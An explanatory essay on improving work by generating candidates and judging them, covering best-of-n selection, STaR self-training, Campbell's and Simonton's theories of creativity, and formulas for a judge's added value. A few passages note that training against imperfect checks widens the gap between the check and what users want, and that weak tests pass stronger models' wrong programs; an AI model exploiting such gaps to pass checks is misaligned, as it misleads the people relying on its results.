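# When Generating and Judging Stops Producing Improvement

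## How does generating candidates and judging them produce improvement?

A poet can improve a line by writing twenty versions and keeping the best one. Scientists use the same method when they propose rival hypotheses and drop those that fail, and AI developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The method works for the poet because they can usually tell a good line from a dull one, even though they can't write a good one on demand. A poet who couldn't tell them apart and picked at random would end up, on average, with a line no better than the first.

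The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates, and the *judge* is whatever scores or selects them. One person often does both jobs. Papers on language models also call the judge a verifier, discriminator or critic. The full loop has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The generator produces several candidates for the same task.
2. **Judge.** The judge scores each candidate or compares them with one another.
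3. **Keep.** The candidates with high scores stay and the rest go. This is *filtering*.
4. **Learn.** The generator changes, so that its next candidates resemble the ones that survived.

A poet who stops after the third step has a better poem, but will write just as many dull lines next week.

### Choosing an output and changing the generator

The fourth step matters because selection alone soon yields little improvement for each added line. Suppose the quality of the poet's lines follows a bell curve and the poet ranks them without error. The best of twenty lines is then on average about 1.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the poet's ordinary line. The best of forty is only about 2.2 above it, and reaching 3 takes roughly four hundred lines. But a poet whose ordinary line has risen to the level of last month's best starts the next twenty from that level.

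Language models allow the same two kinds of gain. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. This is called *sampling*. In *best-of-n* selection, the model samples n answers and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. In *rejection sampling*, the judge keeps every answer that meets a set threshold, and sometimes none does. Where no exact test exists, the judge is often a *reward model*, which developers train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to give the preferred ones higher scores.

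A common measure of what sampling can reach is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a judge that always spots a correct answer among the ten, the model would solve about 65% of the problems, but with a judge that picks at random it would still solve only 10%. Researchers use the term *generation–verification gap* for the rise in average true quality when a judge filters the answers.

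*Distillation* makes this kind of gain last. Developers train a model to produce directly what a slower or filtered process produced. When they train the model on its own selected output, this is called *self-training*. If the model in the example learned perfectly from a perfect judge's picks, it would answer those problems correctly 65% of the time with one attempt instead of ten.

### Why judging is often easier than making

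Checking a completed sudoku takes seconds, because you only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Filling in the grid can take an hour, because a digit that looks right may lead to a contradiction many moves later. The Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the puzzle to explain P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can check a solution quickly can always find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe it cannot, but the question is still open. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the analogue a warm-up to P versus NP.

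Anyone who can check a sudoku can in principle solve one by writing out every possible grid and stopping at the first that passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without exact tests, generalizes this: any verifier can be turned into a generator in the same way, so the difference between the two is the amount of search required. Generating is harder because the result has to satisfy many constraints at once, while judging only reduces a finished object to a score. In creative work the search is harder still, because the result must be new as well as good. Judges of creative work are also only approximate, so selection raises the expected quality without guaranteeing the quality of any single piece.

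That caveat applies to a well-known remark by Aaronson. If P equalled NP, he writes in *Reasons to believe*, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart." The remark vividly illustrates the gap between recognising good work and making it. But appreciating a symphony is not a quick, exact check of the kind that P versus NP concerns, so we would learn little about composers from a proof either way.

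The effort of searching is only one source of the difference between generating and judging. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates computational tasks such as puzzles from factual and aesthetic ones. With facts, the difference is between recognition and recall. A model asked whether Paris is the capital of France chooses between two labels, while a model asked to name the capital must find the answer among all the words it could produce. Aesthetic judgement is the least clear case, because people recognise great prose without being able to explain what makes it great, and there is no objective measure of who judged well.

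*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests whether a small model can learn to judge solutions without learning to produce them. For graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, the researchers paired a valid round trip through every point with an invalid one. They trained several kinds of reward model on these pairs, including one that computes its scores from the language model's own output probabilities. That kind learned to tell valid trips from invalid ones but did not learn to produce a valid trip.

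Judging is not always easier than generating. It is easy by definition in the comparison with sudoku, because NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, judging can be harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, observes that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing its benefits would take years. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. In an extreme case from the theory of computation, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

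In much ordinary delegation, a person who commissions work doesn't need to be able to judge every possible candidate. They can reject anything too obscure to check and ask for something simpler. This fails when all the simpler candidates are bad, or when a candidate looks simple but has a hidden fault.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the information it has. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests does the same for code. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models mark answers to hard mathematics problems and compared their marks with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), scored 0.72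 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer. A hint can help human judges in a similar way. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that people miss many bugs in code, but find it much easier to confirm a bug once a model has pointed to it.

Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular.

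### Babble and Prune

*Babble*, a 2018 essay on the web forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous, mathematically trained writer alkjash, describes an informal version of the loop as an account of human thought. The psychologist Donald Campbell had described creative thought as variation and selection decades earlier, but alkjash borrows from randomised algorithms instead. The essay proposes that the mind finds the next word of a sentence by first "babbling", or producing many possibilities that pass a weak, local filter, such as being the right part of speech. It then "prunes" them with a strong, global filter that tests whether the whole thought reads well and whether the speaker believes it.

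The essay also explains why some people stay silent. If a person's Prune (their filter) is much stricter than their Babble (their generator) is good, everything they think of saying seems embarrassing or empty, so they say nothing. Alkjash expects this especially in people who read and listen much more than they write or speak. Their standards rise because what they read has already been filtered, but they get little practice generating their own candidates. The remedy is to relax the filter for a while. Writing poetry in a strict form does this indirectly, because it replaces the usual tests of meaning and social effect with simple ones, such as rhyme and syllable count, and so leaves all the effort for producing candidates.

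The model rests on introspection, and alkjash calls it simplistic. Readers raised two objections that matter for the loop in general. The first was that babble cannot be random, because there are far too many possible thoughts for random ones ever to pass a serious filter. It has to come from something that already matches patterns well. In the discussion that followed, participants roughly agreed that useful filters move from Prune into Babble over time, so that a practised speaker no longer thinks of the clumsy options. This is the fourth step of the loop, and the essay itself says little about it. The second objection was that generating and filtering is a poor algorithm, and that people can do better by reasoning from the constraints of a problem. This is true of many problems, though such reasoning still has to produce candidates that someone checks.

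The essay ends with a joke in which NP is the god of Babble, whose law is that humans will always be much better at verifying wisdom than at producing it. There is reason to doubt that this will always be true.

### STaR, an early version for language models

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran all four steps on a language model in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is tiny by present standards, and showed it about ten worked examples. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. A program compared the answers with the answer key and kept only the reasoning that led to a correct one. The researchers trained the original model on this reasoning, used the improved model to write new reasoning, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off.

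On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Training the same model on the correct answers alone, without reasoning, gave 60.0%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose much less, from 3.1% to 10.1%.

A problem that the model never solved contributed nothing to the training data, so the loop stopped producing improvement once the model stopped solving new problems. The solution was to give the model the correct answer to a failed problem as a hint, have it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then train it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. On two-digit addition, accuracy went from under 1% to 32% in a single round. The hints helped because they added information from the answer key that the model's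 own attempts had not reached.

The method also needed a generator good enough to begin with. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

STaR's design is still recognisable in later work. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a successor, V-STaR, which also trains a verifier and uses the wrong solutions that STaR discarded. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and reports that rewarding accuracy alone often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

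### Where the loop stalls

The most obvious failure is a weak judge. STaR checked only whether the final answer matched the answer key, so bad reasoning could pass, and even a random guess on a five-option question is right one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to get more candidates, more bad reasoning reached correct answers, and training on it made the model worse. A judge can also look better than it is. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the true answer from a pair without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time on one popular test of truthfulness. It had learned how true options tend to differ from false ones in that test, which may not help with candidates from other sources. In programming, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats every available check as a stand-in for what the user wanted, and warns that training widens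 the gap between them.

Sometimes a learner cannot yet judge its candidates. A beginner who hears no difference between twenty lines can still keep one, but the choice is arbitrary, so practising on it teaches nothing. Davidson and colleagues found a comparable state in language models. When they taught models invented facts, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and with too little exposure they could do neither. A model that can do neither cannot filter its own guesses, so more sampling will not help until something else has taught it to tell them apart.

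Finally, imitation can use up a real advantage. In the earlier example, a perfect judge lifted a model from 10% to 65%. Once the model has learned to reach 65% without the judge, even a perfect judge can add at most another 35 points, and an imperfect one may add much less. As the generator learns to copy what the judge approved, its candidates receive similar scores and filtering changes little. This may mean that the work is excellent, or that the generator has learned everything the judge can teach it and still makes errors the judge can't detect.

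## Where does good judgement come from, according to evolutionary epistemology?

The poet's loop depends on hearing that one line is better than another. Evolutionary epistemology, which studies knowledge as a product of evolution, explains how people and other animals acquire such abilities, and the explanation implies something about where these abilities fail. Donald Campbell introduced the name in 1974. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he declined to be called the founder because the idea had been appearing everywhere for a hundred years. His own version dates from a 1960 article on creative thought.

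### Blind variation and selective retention

Campbell compared a modern physicist with a virus-like ancestor and asked how so much knowledge of the world could have built up between them without anyone supplying it from outside. Each advance went beyond what existing knowledge implied, and Campbell argued that such a step has to be blind. Foresight of the result would already have been knowledge, and its origin would also need explaining. He concluded that blind variation, followed by the retention of what works, underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge". In his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), he reprinted the claim and called it a dogma.

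The process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting and a means of preserving what survives. These correspond closely to the steps of the loop. *The Development and Functioning of Thought* (Cziko, 1995), a book chapter that sets out Campbell's system, includes his warning that varying and preserving work against each other. A mind has to change some of what it preserves to produce anything new, but it would lose what it had learned if it varied everything.

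Much of the trouble comes from the word "blind". In Campbell's sense, a candidate is blind if whoever produces it doesn't yet know whether it will work. It need not be random. A later chapter, *Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995), gives the example of a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card. Even if the thief tries the numbers in order from 0000 to 9999, every attempt is blind, because a failure gives no clue to which number to try next.

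Blindness is also compatible with expertise. A mechanic doesn't check the muffler when an engine won't start, and Campbell accepted that most hypotheses are sensible in this way. But he thought this good sense came from earlier trials and couldn't explain solutions those trials had never reached.

The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view of science, which the Principia Cybernetica Web summarises as "conjectures" and "refutations". Scientists propose theories, and a theory counts as scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. As Kronfeldner (2009) explains in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Popper argued against what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which ideas are trustworthy because they come from observation. Popper and Campbell both held that an idea earns trust by surviving tests, whatever its origin. Campbell added an account of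 the many tests that happen inside the head.

### Judges that stand in for the world

An animal that tested every idea by acting on it would learn slowly and probably die young. Campbell's solution is the *vicarious selector*, an internal process that evaluates ideas in place of a test in the world. Heylighen and Joslyn (1992), in *Vicarious Selectors*, describe it as selecting in anticipation of the environment. It rejects a dangerous action before the animal performs it. It can also be faster than a real test, because a model is simpler than the thing it represents.

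Campbell claimed that these internal judges are themselves discoveries, which earlier blind trials produced and earlier tests retained. He also claimed that each judge runs blind trials of its own, using a glance or a thought in place of a movement that would take more effort or risk.

He arranged such processes in eleven levels, from genetic adaptation at the bottom to science at the top. The problem solving of the bacterium *E. coli* is near the bottom. It keeps swimming while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It has no memory of the direction that failed, so it can generate and judge but not learn.

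For the next levels, Cziko imagines a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. With only his hands, he has to feel his way along the walls and may fall down the stairs before he finds the door. With a cane, he still has to search for the door, but a wrong guess leads to a tap instead of a fall. With an infrared device that turns distance into the pitch of a tone, he can search a whole room without moving. This is close to sight, which Campbell also regarded as a search that replaces movement, though he admitted that most people find the idea hard to accept.

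The house example also works for the higher levels, which Cziko illustrates with the problem of where to put a piano. A sighted guest in the hall considers leaving through the kitchen, sees a cupboard in front of the kitchen door and rejects the route without taking a step. At home that evening, the guest can plan the next visit from memory. A friend can tell the guest that the back door sticks, so the guest doesn't have to find out by trying it. An engineer with a theory of how smoke spreads can rule out the staircase as an escape route even if the house has never had a fire.

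The levels are nested because each judge gets its reliability from a more direct one. The guest's memory of the route came from sight, and sight is reliable because natural selection removed animals whose eyes misled them dangerously. More direct judges also correct less direct ones. If the owner has bricked up a door since the last visit, the guest will remember a route that no longer exists until they see the bricks. If the door is clean glass, sight may mislead the guest too, and walking into the glass will correct the mistake.

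In 1960 Campbell counted even the shape of an animal's body as knowledge. By 1995 he thought this needlessly hindered discussion with other philosophers, and he used the word only for the vicarious processes. He considered these processes more precise than genetic selection about an animal's immediate surroundings, but also more dependent on assumptions.

*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never explained what makes an inner process stand for something in the world. It looks for the answer in how the process regulates an animal's behaviour and internal state. The missing explanation matters for any judge with a good record, because the record alone doesn't show which feature of the candidates the judge is responding to.

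### Where stored judgement fails

Campbell's example of a judge that goes wrong is a New England fruit tree. The species has a rule for responding to the seasons, perhaps based at first on temperature alone and later on the amount of daylight as well. Past frosts and missed warm springs shaped the rule by affecting which trees survived. In some years a late frost still destroys the whole crop. Campbell wrote that the environment such a rule represents is "always a past one".

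This has a consequence for any loop that relies on an internal judge:

1. Campbell's theory implies that a judge prefers some candidates to others because similar preferences survived earlier tests.
2. He adds that those tests happened in the past, and that relying on them assumes that nature is regular and that past samples are representative.
3. It follows, though this is an inference from his theory, that the judge has no evidence about a candidate that differs in some important way from everything the tests covered. It will still give a verdict, and the verdict will be right only if the old pattern happens to continue.
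4. It also follows that asking the same judge about more such candidates yields more verdicts but no new evidence. The error persists until something outside the judge puts a candidate to the test.

Suppose the poet learned to judge verse by reading only rhymed poems. Every line of free verse may then sound like a failure, and writing fifty more will not change that, though listening to an audience might. Cziko gives examples from science of assumptions that once helped researchers but later hindered them. Astronomers had to abandon the belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and physicists the belief that gravity does not affect light. A judge that held to those beliefs would have rejected the better theories.

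The inference doesn't apply to an exact check such as the rules of sudoku, which define what counts as a correct grid. Not every correction needs a new experiment, either. Campbell describes how scholars compare rival explanations and ask which fits best with everything else they believe. This comparison can expose a judge that contradicts itself, but it can't settle a choice between two explanations that fit equally well, and the beliefs it relies on rest on earlier tests.

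One failed test is also a poor reason to change a judge. Campbell thought the fruit tree species was "well-advised" to ignore most bad years, since a rule that changed after every frost would fit little besides last year's weather. Contact with the world therefore corrects a judge slowly, and only if the failures form a pattern.

Past tests may also have rewarded something other than accuracy. Campbell noticed that variation, selection and reproduction described his relatives' Appalachian churches as well as they described science. A belief can spread because it holds a group together. He argued that scientific communities also need to recruit members, fill jobs and keep journals going, and that their leaders may use their power to protect their own theories. Selection therefore gives a reason to trust a belief only to the extent that the facts plausibly influenced which beliefs survived.

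Campbell illustrated this with Darbishire, an early twentieth-century biologist whose teachers opposed Mendel's theory of inheritance. Darbishire's first reports were biased against Mendel. After one opponent questioned him about his data in private letters and another criticised his analysis in print, he changed sides and publicly admitted his errors. Campbell attributes the change to the data, which had not been enough on their own, and to a community in which opponents could question the data and Darbishire could change his mind without losing his job.

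### Simonton's definition of creativity

Campbell never gave an exact definition of blindness or creativity. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, tried to supply both. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute had lasted half a century because neither side had defined its terms. His later review, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

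- *p* is the initial probability of the idea. It is 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and near 0 if it comes only after a long delay.
- *u* is its final usefulness, such as the share of requirements that it meets. Thomas Edison's filament for the light bulb had to satisfy several, and many of the materials he tried failed at least one.
- *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so Simonton puts *v* at about 0.25 for each.

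An idea is creative, in Simonton's definition, if it is original, useful and surprising. Originality is 1 − *p* and surprise is 1 − *v*, so its creativity is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

The opposite of a blind idea is a *sighted* one, which comes to mind readily because the person already knows that it works. Its sightedness is

s = p × u × v.

Suppose an idea was unlikely to occur (*p* = 0.1), turned out to be very useful (*u* = 0.9) and came with an informed hunch that it would be (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. Without the hunch (*v* = 0), its creativity would be 0.81. If its usefulness had been nearly certain beforehand (*v* = 0.9), its creativity would be only 0.081, although the idea would be just as useful.

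An idea whose value is already known scores low because testing it teaches the person almost nothing. Multiplying the three terms makes this strict, since a zero in any of them reduces the whole score to zero. The extreme cases show how the definitions sort ideas:

| Kind of idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method, such as the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
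| Idea that an expert already knows is useless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obvious prediction that unexpectedly fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tinkering that leads nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unforeseen discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful idea, half expected | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Confirming a discovery also lowers its creativity score. Once Archimedes had confirmed his insight, it became the first method he would think of for such problems, and he knew that it worked. All three numbers rose to 1, so the insight's creativity fell to 0. This is the learning step of the loop, and it leaves the generator less to discover in the same place.

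Simonton reports a simulation of 10,000 hypothetical ideas in which the most sighted were the least creative, but he calculated both scores from the same three numbers, so the result illustrates his definitions and is not evidence about real people. All three numbers, including *u*, describe the person's own view. A poet with bad taste could therefore give a bad poem a high score for creativity. The formula measures how much a creator learns by judging an idea, but not whether the judgement is right. Simonton acknowledges that personal and public verdicts may differ, and expects poets to be worse than physicists at predicting what their colleagues will think.

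### Is creative thought blind?

Kronfeldner argues that "blind" conflates at least three different claims about variation. Variation may be *random*, meaning that every candidate is equally likely. It may be *undirected*, the biologist's sense, meaning that a candidate's usefulness does not make it more likely to appear. Or it may be *unjustified*, the sense Campbell later adopted, meaning only that nobody knows in advance whether a candidate is any good. Genetic mutations are undirected but not random in the first sense, since some parts of the genome mutate more often than others.

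Kronfeldner develops the case of critics who argue that scientific ideas are directed. A chemist looking for a catalyst is more likely to think of substances that might work, because the chemist has that problem in mind. The factors that decide which ideas survive therefore also influence which ideas appear, an influence Kronfeldner calls *coupling*. If coupling were complete, every idea would be right and selection would be unnecessary. Biologists call variation undirected only if there is no coupling at all, whereas Campbell's later definition counts anything short of complete coupling as blind.

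Campbell's defenders reply that a chemist's sense of direction must itself have come from earlier trials. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the chemist's new ideas are unguided. Simonton replies instead that blindness comes in degrees. The half-expected idea in the table scores 0.25 on both scales, so he calls it equally guided and blind. This works only because his *v* measures blindness in Campbell's later sense. Kronfeldner accepts that blindness in that sense has degrees, but she thinks the comparison with biological evolution is then mostly lost. She concludes that the two sides largely agree on the facts and disagree about whether to describe them in Darwinian terms. She has the better case on the comparison with biology, but a loop of generating and judging needs only Campbell's weaker sense of blindness, because judging is useful whenever some candidates might be bad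 and nobody yet knows which.

Gabora (2013) makes an objection that affects the loop more directly. Simonton treats Pablo Picasso's sketches for his painting *Guernica* as candidates from which Picasso selected. Gabora replies that each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so they never formed a single set to select from. Simonton's theory allows candidates to arrive one at a time, but if the standard changes between the second sketch and the tenth, it is unclear what it means to say that Picasso selected the tenth over the second.

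Simonton also concedes that when each step of a method directly corrects the error in the previous one, the steps don't count as independent blind variations. Much artistic revision may be like this. Elizabeth Bishop wrote more than a dozen drafts of her poem "One Art", in which lines come and go and even the poetic form changes. Simonton calls these drafts "Pure BVSR" (his abbreviation for blind variation and selective retention), but a critic could describe them as one poem that Bishop reworked a dozen times. Either way we would expect many drafts, but their order might settle the matter. Steady improvement would suggest guided reworking. If the variation is blind, the best version could turn up anywhere, so the artist would sometimes go back to an earlier one. Simonton finds such backtracking in the *Guernica* sketches.

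The remaining objection is that the theory is true by definition. Simonton reports that the psychologist Robert Sternberg called it a "conventional religious faith" rather than a scientific theory. Simonton's own definitions make the problem worse, as he partly admits. If creative ideas and blind ideas are both defined as ideas whose value their creator didn't know beforehand, then no observation could reveal a creative idea that wasn't blind.

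He replies that the theory also predicts how creative work proceeds. People should produce many more ideas than they use, and the quality of those ideas should follow no clear order. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first attempt, he writes, the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity. A single case can't decide this, because he allows for lucky guesses and for people who give up after one attempt, so he asks for a large and representative collection of documented cases. He also warns against relying on artists' memories. Samuel Taylor Coleridge, for example, claimed to have composed "Kubla Khan" whole in an opium dream, but the surviving evidence contradicts him.

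By 2022 Simonton had withdrawn several of his earlier claims. He wrote that calling the theory Darwinian and equating blind variation with random variation had been unwarranted, since Campbell had done neither. He also regretted applying the theory to finished works instead of single thoughts. That change had led to the equal-odds rule, the claim that a creator's rate of success doesn't depend on how much they produce. He no longer regards the rule as a test of Campbell's theory. These concessions bring him closer to his critics and leave a theory that covers almost any method of producing ideas, from daydreaming to systematic search, as long as the person doesn't know beforehand which ideas will work.

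### What the theory implies about stalling if its critics are right

Campbell's boldest claim, that every increase in fit comes from blind variation and selection, is probably too strong as a description of how each process works. Cziko lists exceptions in which the target shapes the result directly. For example, a locksmith can insert a blank key into a lock and cut it according to the marks the lock leaves. Neural networks improve in a similar way when they learn by backpropagation, which uses each error to calculate how to adjust the network. Cziko defends Campbell's claim only for new knowledge, because copying a program moves existing knowledge from one computer to another. Bickhard and Campbell's later paper, *Variations in Variation and Selection*, makes the more modest claim that selection is the form of explanation best suited to such cases of fit.

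These exceptions suggest one way out of a stall. If someone already has the right answer, a learner can improve without being able to judge its own attempts. The answer-key hints in STaR worked partly like this, but such hints are only possible for problems that someone has already solved.

Kronfeldner's account of guidance, if right, helps explain why bad work can remain when a judge finds little left to reject. When the generator's guidance and the judge's preferences come from the same past tests, both are likely to be wrong about the same unfamiliar candidates. The generator won't propose some good ideas, which the judge would reject anyway, and the judge will approve some bad ones.

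Gabora's objection is more hopeful. If working on a piece can change its maker's standards, a judge that is too weak at the start may improve. A poet who struggles with free verse for a month may begin to hear things they didn't hear while writing the first fifty lines. But the new standard might also be worse than the old one. The poet could have just grown used to the sound of their own lines, and would need a reader to find out whether that had happened.

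## How much can a judge of a given accuracy add?

If the poet shows a reader twenty lines and keeps the reader's favourite, the improvement depends on how well the reader can tell good lines from bad and how much the lines differ in quality. Under some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate the improvement from a few measurements.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap formally. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that a generator f gives to the questions in some task. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1 again. This gives a new distribution of answers, written f[w(g)]. The generation–verification gap is the difference in average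 quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

Filtering is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 for answers that reach a threshold and 0 for the rest. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, the weight instead grows exponentially with the score, so low-scoring answers become rarer but don't disappear.

For a single question, some algebra turns the definition into

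gap = Cov(weight, quality) / average weight.

The covariance in the numerator measures how weight and quality vary together. The gap is positive if better answers tend to get more weight, negative if worse answers do, and zero if weight is unrelated to quality. The covariance depends on which answers the generator produces, so a judge that works well with one generator can be useless with another.

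The gap can be misleading when the generator is already good. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*. For each question, they divide the gain by the difference between the best possible quality and the original average, then average the results over all questions. A rise from 99% to 99.5% on one question is a gap of half a percentage point but a relative gap of 50%.

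They list three conditions for a model to improve by training on its own filtered answers:

1. **The candidates differ in quality.** A model that always gives the same answer leaves the judge nothing to choose between.
2. **The judge is informative.** Its weights must go up with true quality among the candidates.
3. **The training is faithful.** The new model must perform about as well as the filtered answers it learned from.

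If the new model's average quality differs from that of the filtered answers by at most ε, the distillation error, then

improvement ≥ gap − ε.

With a gap of 10 points and a distillation error of 3, the new model is at least 7 points better than the old one. It can also improve by more than the gap for reasons unrelated to judging. Some of the models Song and colleagues trained did so in the first round because they had learned to write answers in the format the test required. Comparing a model before and after training is therefore an unreliable way to measure its judge.

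The second condition can fail even for a capable model. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions, but Davidson and colleagues found one with their invented facts.

### A judge that passes or rejects

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct, and that a judge passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers that pass, 64% are correct. The gap is 24 points and the relative gap is 40%.

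A judge that passed 80% of both correct and wrong answers would keep 32 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, so 40% would still be correct. That percentage stays the same at any pass rate, as long as the rate is equal for correct and wrong answers. Being stricter therefore helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

This kind of filter multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 80/30, or about 2.7. The benefit of the same judge therefore varies with the generator:

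| Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 8% |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

When the generator is weak, most of the answers the judge accepts are still wrong. Training the model on them would mainly teach it its own mistakes, though fewer than if the answers were unfiltered.

The table assumes that the judge's pass rates stay the same as the generator improves, which is often false. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 older models on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the judge and a larger set as the ground truth. The basic tests missed a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, passing 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

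Drawing more answers doesn't change the 64% figure, but it makes it more likely that at least one answer passes. Suppose the model draws N answers and submits one at random from those that pass, or nothing if none do. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s is the chance that an answer passes (0.50 in the example) and a is the chance that it is correct and passes (0.32). One draw succeeds only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% the model would get with no judge at all, because the judge rejects some correct answers and there is no second attempt. Two draws succeed 48% of the time and five succeed 62% of the time, but no number of draws gets above 64%. Iyengar found the same loss in practice with an AI agent that fixes software bugs. With a single attempt per bug, adding a filter lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

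### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n selection relies on a judge's scores instead of a pass mark. The gain has a simple formula if quality and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the score is a perfect guide:

gain = ρ × σ × eₙ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, and eₙ is the average number of standard deviations by which the largest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write machine-learning programs, includes a short proof. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality ρ standard deviations above average. The top score among n candidates is on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected quality is ρ × eₙ standard deviations above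 average. Breeders use the same equation to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the best animals.

There is no simple formula for eₙ, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table of its values. With σ set to 1, they give these gains:

| n | eₙ | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
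| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.01 |

Under the same assumptions, a judge shown two candidates picks the better one with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is about 60% for ρ = 0.3 and 80% for ρ = 0.8.

Extra candidates are a poor substitute for a better judge. Ten times as many candidates raise the weak judge's gain from 0.46 to 0.75, still well below the 1.23 that the strong judge achieves with ten. The weak judge would need roughly 30,000 candidates to match that. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives a similar example with accuracies reported for real judges. A judge that ranks 61.5% of pairs correctly needs 907 candidates to match the gain that a judge with 79.4% accuracy gets from eight.

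The winner's score also overstates its quality. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives this for scientific papers ranked by citations. If a score is true quality plus independent error, and both follow bell curves, then an item that scores c above average has an expected quality ρ² × c above average. With ρ = 0.3, a score 10 points above average implies a quality 0.9 points above it. Choosing the top scorer is still the best use of the scores.

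*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the formula on real judges. A perfect judge would gain σ × eₙ, so a judge with correlation ρ should capture a share ρ of that gain. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores across all the answers correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings that stood in for true quality. But much of this correlation came from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible gain, compared with the 27% that the formula predicts from the within-prompt correlation.

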